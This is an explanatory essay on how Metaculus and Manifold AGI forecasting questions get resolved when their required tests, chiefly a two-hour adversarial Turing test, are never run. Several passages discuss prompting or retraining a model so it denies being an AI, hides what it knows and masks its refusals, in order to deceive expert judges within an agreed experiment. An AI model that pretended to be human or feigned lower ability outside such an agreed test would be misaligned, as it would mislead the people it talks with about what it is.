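# Resolving AGI forecasting questions when the required test is never conducted

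## How AGI forecasting questions are written and settled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people can. It has no agreed definition, so people who collect forecasts of its arrival have to replace the term with something checkable, usually a list of tests. Several widely quoted AGI dates come from questions that use two such lists, both on the forecasting website Metaculus. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one, from about 1,900. Earlier that year, the medians were June 2028 and February 2033.

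Both lists include a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. No one still runs the contest named in one list, and no one has organised the two-hour test described in the other. A forecast that gives an exact day therefore depends, at least on its face, on an event that no one has arranged.

In 2023, the technology news site The Decoder reported that Metaculus users expected weak AGI to be publicly announced in January 2026. About a year earlier, they had expected it in October 2042. The question was still open after January 2026, but that alone doesn't show whether AI systems couldn't pass the required tests or nobody ran them.

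### Platforms, markets and resolvers

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, a site where users put probabilities on future events. Users enter a percentage for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution over dates for a "when" question. The site combines everyone's answers into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

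Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine how it will be settled. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, since forecasters are agreeing to a method of scoring. The background notes on a question's page don't affect how it is settled, except occasionally on older questions whose criteria aren't sufficient on their own. The official settlement of a question is called its resolution, and whoever has the authority to settle it is the resolver. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can formally resolve a public question, though someone else may make the underlying judgement if the question's text provides for it.

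The site scores forecasts only after administrators resolve the question. In one of its worked examples, a question runs for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster who held 80% throughout earns 70 points on the "baseline" score, and one who entered a forecast of 20% on the second day loses 68. If administrators close a question as Ambiguous or Annulled (the labels for questions that end without a usable answer), its forecasts are never scored.

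Unlike Metaculus, Manifold is a prediction market, where users bet a play currency called mana by buying shares in an outcome. Manifold's *FAQ* explains that each correct share pays one mana at resolution, so traders who will pay 75 mana for a possible return of 100 are in effect putting the chance at 75%. The market's creator resolves it using their own judgement, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances. Traders can sell their shares instead of waiting for resolution, while Metaculus forecasters, who hold no shares, can withdraw their forecasts.

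Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a copy of one of the two Metaculus questions, and its creator has committed to settling it by the same criteria. Other Manifold markets use their own criteria. For example, *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test".

### The "weakly general AI" question

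The older of the two Metaculus questions comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and opened on 18 January 2020. The account name almost certainly belongs to Aguirre, the site's co-founder. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full text. It is what forecasters call a bundle question, one that resolves only when a single system meets every item on a list. The system must be able to:

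1. Reliably pass a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, now defunct, and when Metaculus users tried to forecast its silver medal directly, in Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), the question ended as Ambiguous.
2. Score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which the reader has to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
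3. Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam (in 2016 that meant a score of 600). The system works from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms, on the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

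Aguirre meant these as things that a typical college-educated person could easily do.

The requirement that the system be "unified" matters as much as any of the four tests. The system must be integrated enough that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while playing the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialist programs wired together for the occasion, not to test introspection. It also means that nobody can settle the question by taking the best published score on each test from four different models.

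### The "general AI" question

Seven months later, on 23 August 2020, a harder question opened, from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Matthew Barnett has written several AI questions for the site. Here the yardstick is what "at least some humans" can do, and the system must be able to:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions, to favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine. A single pass is enough, and so is a pass in a sufficiently similar test, if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.
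2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, working autonomously from human-readable instructions once someone has fitted it with suitable actuators. Again, one demonstration will do.
3. Average at least 90% on the question-and-answer dataset that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built, which consists of multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic and professional subjects.
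4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, with only one answer allowed per problem. Generating many answers and keeping the best does not count.

The same "unified" clause applies, with the model car in place of the video game.

The question's wording has changed over time. For the Hendrycks condition, the Manifold copy requires at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average, while the Metaculus text that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* captured on 15 March 2026 requires only the 90% average. At least part of the list was also written after the question opened, since it specifies a "circa-2021" model kit. The live page governs forecasts on Metaculus, but it is less clear which version applies to the Manifold copy, whose creator promised "the same criteria".

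### The 2022 tournament question

A third question combined requirements from both. It came from a four-month tournament on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on shorter-run questions) and 89 experts. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the question asked for the date of "advanced AI", meaning when the first unified system would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of" that could reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions competently across diverse fields, handle the interview-level APPS problems, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours or less. This question kept Barnett's Turing test but replaced the model car task with Aguirre's Atari game.

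Hadshar ranks this list as harder than the weak Metaculus question and easier than the general one, but the forecasts don't follow that order. When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, while the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the general one. The superforecasters' date for this list was twenty years later than the Metaculus date for the harder general question, so differences in the criteria can't explain the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes the date of advanced AI among the tournament questions to look at in 2030, and by then somebody will need to judge whether the Turing test condition has been met.

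### Which conditions need an organised event

Most items on these lists need only a computer and someone willing to run the test. The Winograd sentences, the Hendrycks questions and the APPS problems are published datasets, and a laboratory can score its own model on them in private. The SAT condition is nearly as simple, although only the developer is likely to know how many SAT exams were in the training data. *Montezuma's Revenge* takes more effort because the limit on playing time applies to how the system learned the game. Someone has to set up that experiment and count the hours, though one team can do it alone.

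The model car task requires a physical demonstration with a robot, a kit and presumably a camera. A developer could stage this without anyone else's cooperation.

To hold a Turing test, an organiser has to recruit and brief judges and human participants, keep them motivated (for two hours in Barnett's version), and decide beforehand what counts as a pass. The system's developer may not want to pay for this, and if it did, some people would doubt whether the judges had really tried. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the weak question's four conditions for a machine to meet because it is the only adversarial one. The adversarial format also makes the test awkward to organise, since it needs people whose job is to make the system fail.

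Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, which the site credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant looking into the future could tell you definitively whether its criteria had been met. Suppose the clairvoyant sees a future with very capable AI systems in which nobody ever holds a two-hour adversarial Turing test. They could report with confidence that no demonstration took place, but they could not simply look up whether any of those systems was "able to reliably pass" the test.

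### The routes to a resolution

The two Metaculus questions can be settled in ways other than a demonstration. Barnett's text, as copied on Manifold, lists three ways and settles the question by "whichever comes first".

The most obvious way to resolve the question is direct demonstration, in which somebody shows a single system meeting all four criteria. This is the route that requires the Turing test, or one sufficiently similar.

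The question can also resolve without a test, on a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system could meet the four conditions. The statement has to address these criteria, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI by its own definition would not be enough. For Barnett's question, the statement would also have to cover the model car task. The clause sets no standard for "credible", and it is unclear how a developer could make a confident and credible statement about a two-hour interrogation that its system had never undergone.

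The remaining way to settle the question is a majority vote by a special committee of three, made up of Barnett and two AI experts whom he chooses in good faith. The clause does not restrict the evidence they may use, so they could decide on general grounds that a system would pass. It also does not say what would trigger a vote or set a deadline for one, so Barnett is not obliged to convene the committee in 2027 or at any other time.

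Two of the three routes need no test, even though the title contains the word "tested". Someone who read only the title of either question would reasonably assume that a test was required. Metaculus now advises question writers to make the title match the conditions. Its current guidelines also tell writers not to give question authors any authority over resolution, but both of these older questions give their authors some.

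Aguirre's weak AGI question gives its panel a narrower role than Barnett's general one does. In the text that Our World in Data reproduces, the question resolves by demonstration or by a confident credible statement from the developers, and the author and two experts vote only "in case of contention" over whether a given system meets the criteria. The natural reading is that somebody must first run the tests or claim that a system would pass them, and the vote then deals with objections. On a looser reading, a dispute among forecasters about a well-known model would be contention enough. If the natural reading is right, the weak question is harder to settle than the general one when nobody holds the Turing test and no developer makes a statement, because Barnett's committee could still act but Aguirre's panel could not.

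Both questions resolve to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that it met the criteria came later. For example, if a laboratory publishes a report on a new model in March 2027, and the model passes a full Turing test run by a university group in the autumn of 2028, the answer is March 2027, provided that the report described the relevant abilities and the model meets the other conditions. The test can also take place very late, because Metaculus lists closing dates of 24 December 2199 for the general question and 1 January 2200 for the weak one.

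## Having an ability, passing a test and publishing the result

Both Metaculus questions ask in their titles when a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", which combines three steps into a single event. But a system may be good enough to pass a Turing test long before anyone gives it one, and it may pass one without the public hearing about it.

The capability date is the day a system first exists that would meet the conditions if somebody tested it. The test date is the day a system actually passes, and the report date is the day somebody publishes that it passed. The three dates come in that order unless a system passes by luck, but years may separate them, and the last two may never come. If a system passes a laboratory's private test and the laboratory never publishes the result, there is a test date but no report date.

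Suppose that in November 2027 a laboratory finishes training a model that would meet every condition on one of the Metaculus lists. It publishes a technical report on the model's abilities in February 2028. A university group runs the full Turing test in June 2030, the model passes, and the group's paper comes out in January 2031. The capability date is November 2027, the test date is June 2030 and the report date is January 2031. The two Metaculus questions would instead resolve to February 2028, the date of the first public report on the system.

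### Which date each wording picks out

Manifold's *AGI When?* is the closest to a question about the capability date. It resolves to the year in which a suitable system "exists", which would be 2027 in the example. On the market's page, one trader reports selling shares because a resolution seemed to need someone "bothering to make the test", and another asks how anyone can know that present-day AI would not already pass. Both worries are reasonable. The wording doesn't require a test, but whoever settles the market has to pick a year on some evidence, and the criteria, still marked as a draft, don't specify what evidence would be enough.

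Other questions require an event to happen. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) refers to a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The word "complete" means that a model that could have passed the test but never took it does not count.

Barnett later wrote a question about the Turing test alone, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It opened on 19 July 2022, and in October 2025 its 175 forecasters put the date at 10 May 2029. It defines its terms much more fully than the bundle questions do:

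- A Turing test is any trial in which an AI system has instructions to pretend to be human, while judges try to tell it from the human participants, known as confederates. Any format will do if it allows natural language.
- The test is "long" if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- It is "informed" if all the judges and all the confederates have an expert's understanding of current AI and of how it fails.
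- It is "adversarial" if the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI and the confederates try in good faith to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, 20% is one person, so the AI passes if at least half of the judges name a human as their best guess for the impostor. If the judges guessed at random among the six participants, about five in six would name a human, so an AI can be noticeably less convincing than the humans and still pass. The test is difficult because of who the judges are and how long they have.

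This question resolves on the first day someone publishes a credible document indicating that an AI passed such a test, even though its title is about the pass itself. Metaculus administrators judge whether the test was well designed, and they try to exclude trials with cheating or conflicts of interest. In the example, the answer would be January 2031, provided the university group's judges and confederates were experts. If an AI passed but nobody wrote up the result, the question would stay open.

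The same facts therefore give an answer of 2027, 2028 or 2031, depending on the question's wording. Someone comparing these forecasts could easily mistake a difference in wording for a disagreement about AI.

### Whether an untested system can already qualify

The two bundle questions are harder to sort, because they describe a system by what it is "able to reliably pass" and then ask when such a system will be "tested". Some people conclude from the first phrase that the conditions may already have been met. Their argument has three premises:

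1. The criteria concern what a system can do.
2. Some existing system can do all of it.
3. The lack of a test does not take the ability away.

If all three hold, a system that meets the criteria already exists, whether or not anyone has organised a Turing test.

The text gives the first premise good support. All four conditions in the weak question, as Our World in Data reproduces them, begin with "able to" or "be able to". In the general question, a single demonstration of a pass "will be sufficient" for the Turing condition, which doesn't make it necessary. The condition on academic knowledge fits the premise less well. In Manifold's copy of the general question, it requires competence "as measured by" particular scores, and somebody has to obtain those scores.

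The second premise is an empirical claim, and most of the disagreement should be about it. The missing test would have shown whether a given model could hold out for two hours against hostile questioning. Anyone who relies on this premise needs other evidence for it, and that evidence has to be about a single system that meets all four conditions.

Philosophers would mostly grant the third premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) separates general from specific abilities with the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and ball. She loses it when she has no racquet or court, but she keeps the general ability, because she is trained and has served many times. A model is in much the same position when no one has run the test, except that it may never have performed the task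 before. The criteria must concern general ability, because otherwise a system would qualify only while judges were testing it.

So the argument does show that a system can meet the criteria before anyone tests it, but it doesn't follow that this answers the question. The weak question's text uses the list of criteria to define "AI system", and the sentence just before the list asks when the first such system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". On this reading, an untested system can count as an "AI system", but it doesn't answer the question until it has been tested and publicly announced.

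The settlement clauses, however, suggest a looser reading of "tested", since they accept a developer's statement that a system "is able to satisfy these criteria". If "tested" meant that the system had to take every test on the list, such a statement could never be enough by itself. The two parts make most sense together if "tested" means tested in some serious way, as developers routinely test new models, and not necessarily by the named tests. The 2022 tournament question is stricter, since "trained, tested, and publicly known of" is part of the question itself.

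Even on the generous reading, ability alone does not resolve the question. Somebody has to demonstrate the system or vouch for it, or a panel has to vote. The answer is then backdated, so the correct date may already have passed while the question is still open. Forecasters noticed this gap between ability and resolution years ago. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander quotes a highly ranked Metaculus user who was less concerned with whether an AI could meet the conditions within a decade than with whether any given AI "will do all these tests or get said statement".

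### A model trained to say that it is an AI

Suppose a model can converse as well as any person, but its developer has trained it to say that it is an AI whenever somebody asks. Developers have little reason to train a model to deny being one. In an adversarial Turing test, somebody will ask in the first minute, and the model will fail. One could say either that the model lacks the ability to pass or that it has the ability but its training prevents it from passing.

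The philosophy of dispositions offers a close parallel. Dispositions are properties, such as fragility, that concern what a thing would do in certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest account, on which a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. In the 1990s, Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird objected that a glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow but still seems fragile. Johnston called the packing a mask, meaning something that stops a disposition from showing itself but doesn't remove it.

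Abilities may work in the same way. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, examine the view that to have an ability is to be disposed to succeed when you try. If that is right, trained honesty could keep a model from passing without removing its ability to pass, as packing keeps a glass from breaking though the glass is still fragile. But they argue that this view inherits problems from an older one, which says you can do something if you would do it when you tried. A standard objection to the older view is that someone who cannot bring herself to try seems unable to do the thing, even if she would succeed if she tried, and the trained model looks a lot like this person.

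The model also differs from the glass in that the packing is outside the glass, while the effects of training are inside the model. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that an agent's own contrary dispositions cannot count as masks if they are intrinsic and relatively permanent. Sungho Choi supports the same conclusion with an example that Kittle (2015) discusses in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. Aluminium has the sort of microstructure that makes metals rust, but a protective layer of oxide quickly forms on it. We say that aluminium doesn't rust, rather than that it is disposed to rust and its oxide masks this. By the same reasoning, a model that always gives itself away can't pass the test.

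Randolph Clarke disagrees, citing a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He thinks he was able to score but failed that time because of another trait of his own, a tendency to drop the ball while running.

Kittle suggests that it is absurd to credit one thing with two opposing dispositions only if both are strong and apply in the same circumstances. A healthy bird isn't disposed to fall in ordinary air, because it reliably flies there, though it may well be disposed to fall in a vacuum. Young Clarke could have both of his traits because neither was strong. Perhaps he would have scored on 30% of such runs and dropped the ball on 20%.

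This test is useful for the honest model. Many models that tell a sincere user they are AI will still play a human character when asked, and Barnett's later question includes the instruction to pretend in its definition of a Turing test. If the model follows that instruction, its honesty with sincere users doesn't interfere with the test. There is some evidence that models do follow it. A comment on Manifold's market cites a five-minute test in which participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to act human, as the real person 73% of the time.

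If the model reveals that it is an AI even under that instruction, the two dispositions conflict, and the word "reliably" in the Metaculus criteria matters. If the model does so in response to only 1% of pointed questions, and the judges ask 100 of them in two hours, its chance of never doing so is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. With those odds it might pass once, but it would not pass reliably.

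It also matters what "the system" includes. Sometimes the only thing stopping a model from passing is a standing instruction that the developer adds to each conversation. Anyone with access can delete the instruction without changing the model, so, as with the packed glass, it seems fair to say that the model can pass. If the obstacle is in the trained model itself and no instruction gets round it, removing it takes further training, which produces a different model. The existing model then lacks the ability, although its developer may be able to build one that has it within weeks.

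### Surveys that ask what is feasible

Some surveys of AI researchers ask about that last possibility directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 researchers about the timing of milestones, including 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible if at least one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". The definition continued: "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." If a leading laboratory could retrain the honest model to pass within a year, passing is already feasible under this definition. A task can therefore become feasible before the capability date, and can do so even if nobody ever builds the system.

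An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), instead asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which is a report date. A researcher with the same beliefs about the technology should give a later year under this wording, or at least no earlier one, so a gap between the two surveys' forecasts need not reflect a change of mind.

Forecasts about feasibility are hard to check. Alexander graded a 2016 survey that used the same definition by looking up the year in which each milestone "happened", and admitted that this was difficult and subjective. The researchers' median date for AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds was 2020. Alexander marked it as a miss because no AI had done it. Under the survey's definition, though, the researchers were right if a leading laboratory could have done it within a year of deciding to. A list of past achievements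 can show that a milestone was feasible, but can't rule it out. Another milestone was to "play well enough to win the World Series of Poker". All three judges counted it as met after a program called Pluribus beat human players, including a former World Series champion, in 2019, although the program had not entered the World Series.

Respondents may also answer a question about feasibility as if it were about adoption. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The survey team suggests, among other explanations, that respondents thought the occupations question required employers to actually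 adopt the machines. If that explains even part of the 69-year gap, some AI researchers forecast adoption despite the instruction.

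## How a required test or result goes missing

Even a system that could meet every condition on one of the lists needs somebody to test it and somebody to publish the outcome. The result may be missing because the contest that ran the test has ended, because the test never had an organiser and nobody has a good reason to become one, or because a developer is keeping the result or the only copy of the model private. The cause matters to forecasters because a rich enthusiast could revive a contest next year but couldn't test a model that a company hasn't released.

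### The Loebner Prize

In 1990 the American inventor Hugh Loebner agreed with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts to fund a contest based on the Turing test. According to the contest's website, *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, he pledged $100,000 and a solid gold medal for the first computer whose responses nobody could tell from a person's. Each year the most human-like program entered won a bronze medal and a smaller cash prize, regardless of its quality. The rules later added a silver medal, worth $25,000, for a program that could pass in text alone, while the gold also required it to handle pictures and sound. Loebner planned to end the contest once somebody won the gold.

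The contest first took place in 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. It later moved between venues, including Loebner's New York apartment for two years. From 2014 the AISB, a British society for AI research, organised it at Bletchley Park. The format also changed. In some years judges had only five minutes with each program, and the 25-minute conversation became standard in 2010. People who discuss the silver medal today usually mean the 2018 contest, the last in the traditional form.

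In 2018 the organisers of the Loebner Prize chose the finalists by asking each program the same 20 questions, with no follow-up. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) covers eleven programs. When asked whether it consented to the conversation being recorded, one program replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero.

The finals were much harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes four rounds with four judges, four programs and four humans. In each round, each judge spent 25 minutes exchanging instant messages with one program and one human, then had to say which was which. Each program faced all four judges, for 100 minutes in total, and won the silver medal if it fooled at least half of them.

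With so few judges, luck matters a lot. If a program imitates a human perfectly, each judge is in effect tossing a coin. The chance that at least two of the four pick the program as the human is 11/16, or about 69%, so a perfect program would miss the medal almost one time in three. The threshold may not always have been half the judges. One of the 2014 judges, in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, puts it at three out of four. A perfect program would meet that threshold only 5/16 of the time, or about 31%. Aguirre's question doesn't specify a year, which matters if the threshold changed.

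No program came close under either rule. The BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* (2019) reported that winners typically scored about 30 out of 100, when 70 would have counted as human enough. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku had won four times by then, told the BBC that the judges could usually spot the machine after a few questions. The judges were not specialist interrogators, and the 2014 panel included two computer scientists and James May, a presenter of the motoring programme *Top Gear*.

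Loebner died in December 2016, and by September 2019 the BBC was reporting that the prize no longer had funding. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) describes that month's contest as a four-day public exhibition with 17 chatbots, more than 300 visitors and workshops for over 200 schoolchildren. Mitsuku won again. There were no human competitors, and visitors knew that they were talking to machines, so no program could have earned a silver medal by being mistaken for a human. In November 2020 the BBC's *Robot Bores* called the competition defunct.

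When Aguirre's question opened, the last traditional contest was 16 months in the past, and the loss of funding had been in the news for four months. The question's condition can still be met because it requires a test as demanding as Loebner's, not the medal itself. Metaculus closed its question about the medal as Ambiguous in October 2021, about a month after opening it. For Aguirre's question, the end of the prize removed the people who would have tested a promising program every September without being asked.

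### The Winograd contest

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of sentences and a contest, but only the sentences are still in use. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2011 as a better test than the Turing test. In his best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too large", and the computer has to say what "it" refers to. If "large" becomes "small", the answer switches from the trophy to the suitcase. The answers can be marked without judges.

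The software company Nuance sponsored the only Winograd contest ever held, which offered a $25,000 prize. It took place on 11 July 2016 at a large AI conference and had four contestants, according to *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by the organisers Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that they entered six systems. The opening round consisted of 60 ambiguous pronouns taken from existing texts such as children's books, and a system needed 90% to advance to a round of true Winograd schemas. The best system got 58%, so the organisers never held that round, and no system attempted a Winograd schema in the contest.

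The organisers offered the contest again for a conference in 2018 but cancelled it because too few people wanted to enter. Nuance then withdrew. Commonsense Reasoning, the website that hosted the contest, announced a plan to make it an offline competition, but Kocijan and colleagues call the 2016 contest the "first and last running".

The end of this contest mattered less than the end of Loebner's because the test sentences are public. In November 2019 a research team reported 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences, two months before Aguirre's question opened with a threshold of 90%. That may be why the question asks for a "robust version" of the challenge. The standard set has known weaknesses. An earlier team found that simple word associations give away the answer to 37 of the sentences. For example, in a story about a storm and a roof, the roof is the thing that gets "repaired". Any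 model trained on large amounts of web text may also have seen the sentences and their answers.

A live contest would have dealt with that second problem by using questions nobody had seen. Ernest Davis, one of the organisers, wrote 60 new schemas in the autumn of 2015 and, as of the 2022 paper, had never published them. Davis found that he could write about three an hour, though he was a little slower with the 2015 batch, so someone skilled at it could perhaps write 60 replacements in a week.

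Both contests ended for lack of sponsors or entrants while machines were still doing badly, before the arrival of systems that might have made the contests interesting.

### What a two-hour test would cost

Barnett's two-hour test has never had an organiser. Running it would not cost much, so expense probably doesn't explain the lack of one.

Suppose someone organises the strict version from his 2022 question and recruits ten expert judges and five expert confederates. The cheapest format is a single two-hour group conversation, which takes 30 hours of expert time. In a more thorough design, every judge would spend two hours alone with the AI and two hours with each confederate, which takes 120 hours for the judges and 100 for the confederates. If the experts charge $200 an hour, the group conversation costs $6,000 and the separate interviews cost $44,000. By comparison, Loebner offered $25,000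 for the silver medal alone.

The total time is also not unusual for research. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a Turing test in which 284 people each took part in eight five-minute rounds, about 190 hours in total. But those participants needed no special knowledge, and each spent 40 minutes. In the searching design, each judge has to concentrate for 12 hours and be one of the fairly few people who know how AI systems fail. Many of these people work for the company that made the system or for a competitor, and Metaculus tries to exclude trials with conflicts of interest.

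Somebody also has to prepare the machine, giving it a life story that stays consistent for two hours and replies that arrive at a believable typing speed. For the version in Barnett's bundle question, it also needs to handle images and audio files. It has to hide much of what it knows, too. In an example from Worswick, quoted in *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a program that gives the exact population of Norway sounds less human than one that says it has no idea. Much of the work therefore goes into making a capable system look less capable, and few customers would pay for that.

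### Why nobody volunteers

University researchers still run Turing tests, and *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports one in Finnish with 36 games. But short tests with ordinary participants already give them publishable results. The field also largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a Cambridge University research centre. That piece announces an article in *Science* that urges researchers to stop asking whether an AI system can imitate a person.

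People who want a public test of AGI tend to design a new one. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the system must do work tasks as well as a human hire would. According to a reader's post about Ng's newsletter, *The Batch*, the judge could design an experience lasting several days and keep it secret beforehand. This test would take more work to organise than Barnett's and would arguably be more informative, but it would do little to help resolve the Metaculus questions unless whoever resolves them accepts it as similar enough to the required test.

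A developer has even less to gain. A pass would bring headlines about a machine that can deceive experts for two hours, and rivals would quote a failure. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who judged the Loebner Prize twice, told the BBC in 2019 that big technology companies might dislike independent evaluation or worry about competing with one another. He was guessing at their reasons, but the companies did stay out of the contest. The closest to an exception was Apple's assistant Siri, which somebody entered unofficially in 2013 and which came 14th.

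Developers also have rules against their models passing as people. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Such a rule needn't stop a model from playing a person in an agreed experiment. Cameron Jones, who ran the American study with 284 participants, says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can show human humour and fallibility "if given the right prompts".

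Passing a model off as human is harder when expert judges have two hours to question it. They know that commercial models refuse certain requests, often in a recognisable tone. A judge could ask each participant how to make a chemical weapon. The humans will probably say that they don't know, make a joke, or ask why the judge wants to know. If a model replies with a short lecture, the judge can identify it, however intelligent it is. A good prompt might fix the tone. If it doesn't, somebody has to retrain the model, and for most of the leading models only the developer can do that.

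This has made traders on Manifold pessimistic. When one asked when the actual tests would take place, another answered, "Don't think there are any actual tests planned." The trader who sold their shares over the missing test also expected the answer to come years late, because the leading models will be "heavily constrained to not appear human" and the market would have to wait for a cruder alternative.

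Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are free to download, so a determined university group could do it without asking a company. But no group has said it will.

Nobody had publicly run or announced a two-hour adversarial Turing test by early December 2026. The only date traders mention is 2029, when the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor falls due.

### The model car and the video game

The Ferrari condition has a milder form of the same problem. A robotics company wants to show its robots folding laundry or packing boxes, since customers will pay for that. Assembling a 1:8 model of a 1979 racing car is a fair test of dexterity and following instructions, but it isn't a product. Barnett's text allows an equivalent task, so a commercial demonstration might count if someone with authority agrees that it's equivalent.

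Requiring a single system to pass every test makes it less likely that one will meet the criteria by chance. A robotics company could build a robot that excels at assembly and never test its conversation, and a chatbot company may have no robot arms to use in an assembly test.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is similar. A laboratory could run the experiment, but it would need to care about the result on a video game from 1984. Loebner's money once gave people a reason to attempt a task that had no other use, but none of these tasks has a comparable sponsor.

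### Scores that nobody publishes

Developers decide which test results to publish. The Hendrycks exam, usually known as MMLU, was a standard part of model announcements in 2023 and 2024. Once the leading models all scored around 90%, another such score did little to promote a model, and developers turned to harder exams. Some 2025 system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, gave results for translated versions of MMLU instead of the original. APPS was never as prominent, and developers have more often reported other programming tests.

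A published score may also leave out the detail that a question needs. The Manifold copy requires a minimum score in every MMLU subject, and an overall average doesn't show whether a model reached it. Similarly, an APPS score that counts the best of several attempts doesn't give the single-attempt accuracy that the question requires.

When the model is sold to the public, anyone with an account can fill these gaps by running both tests and publishing the scores. If nobody has done so, it is probably because nobody needed the results, and a forecaster who wants them could do it in a weekend.

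An outsider can give a model the SAT and mark it, but can't check whether the model meets the condition's limit on SAT exams in the training data, because developers seldom publish what that data contains. Models learn from enormous collections of web pages, and practice exams are common on the web, so a leading model has very likely seen more of them than the question allows. A perfect score from such a model would therefore leave the condition unsettled. Meeting the condition exactly might require training a model specially on data without the exams, which nobody has a reason to do.

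### Models that outsiders can't reach

Outsiders can't do any of this testing if the model is closed. In 2020 Worswick wanted to compare Mitsuku, by then renamed Kuki, with the big companies' chatbots. Google had announced a chatbot called Meena and said it was the best in the world, but Worswick complained to the BBC that Google "wouldn't let anyone talk to it".

Facebook had released the code for its chatbot, Blenderbot, so Pandorabots, which owned the chatbot Kuki, could have the two talk without Facebook's approval. Viewers voted on which seemed more human-like, and Kuki had 79% of about 15,000 votes when the broadcaster reported on it. But Facebook didn't know which version of Blenderbot Pandorabots was using or how it had set it up, and Pandorabots both organised the contest and owned the winner. So an open model lets outsiders run a test without permission, but the developer can still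 say that they tested the wrong version or tested it badly.

In 2026, some of the most striking results came from models that the public couldn't use. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In October, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science.

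Mathematicians can accept these results without using the models, because they can check a proof line by line wherever it came from. They can't check a Turing test that way. A developer's transcript shows how one conversation went, but not whether the judges were trying, how many other conversations the developer left out, or how the model would have answered a tougher question. To find out, new judges have to question the model themselves, and if it is unreleased, they need the developer's permission.

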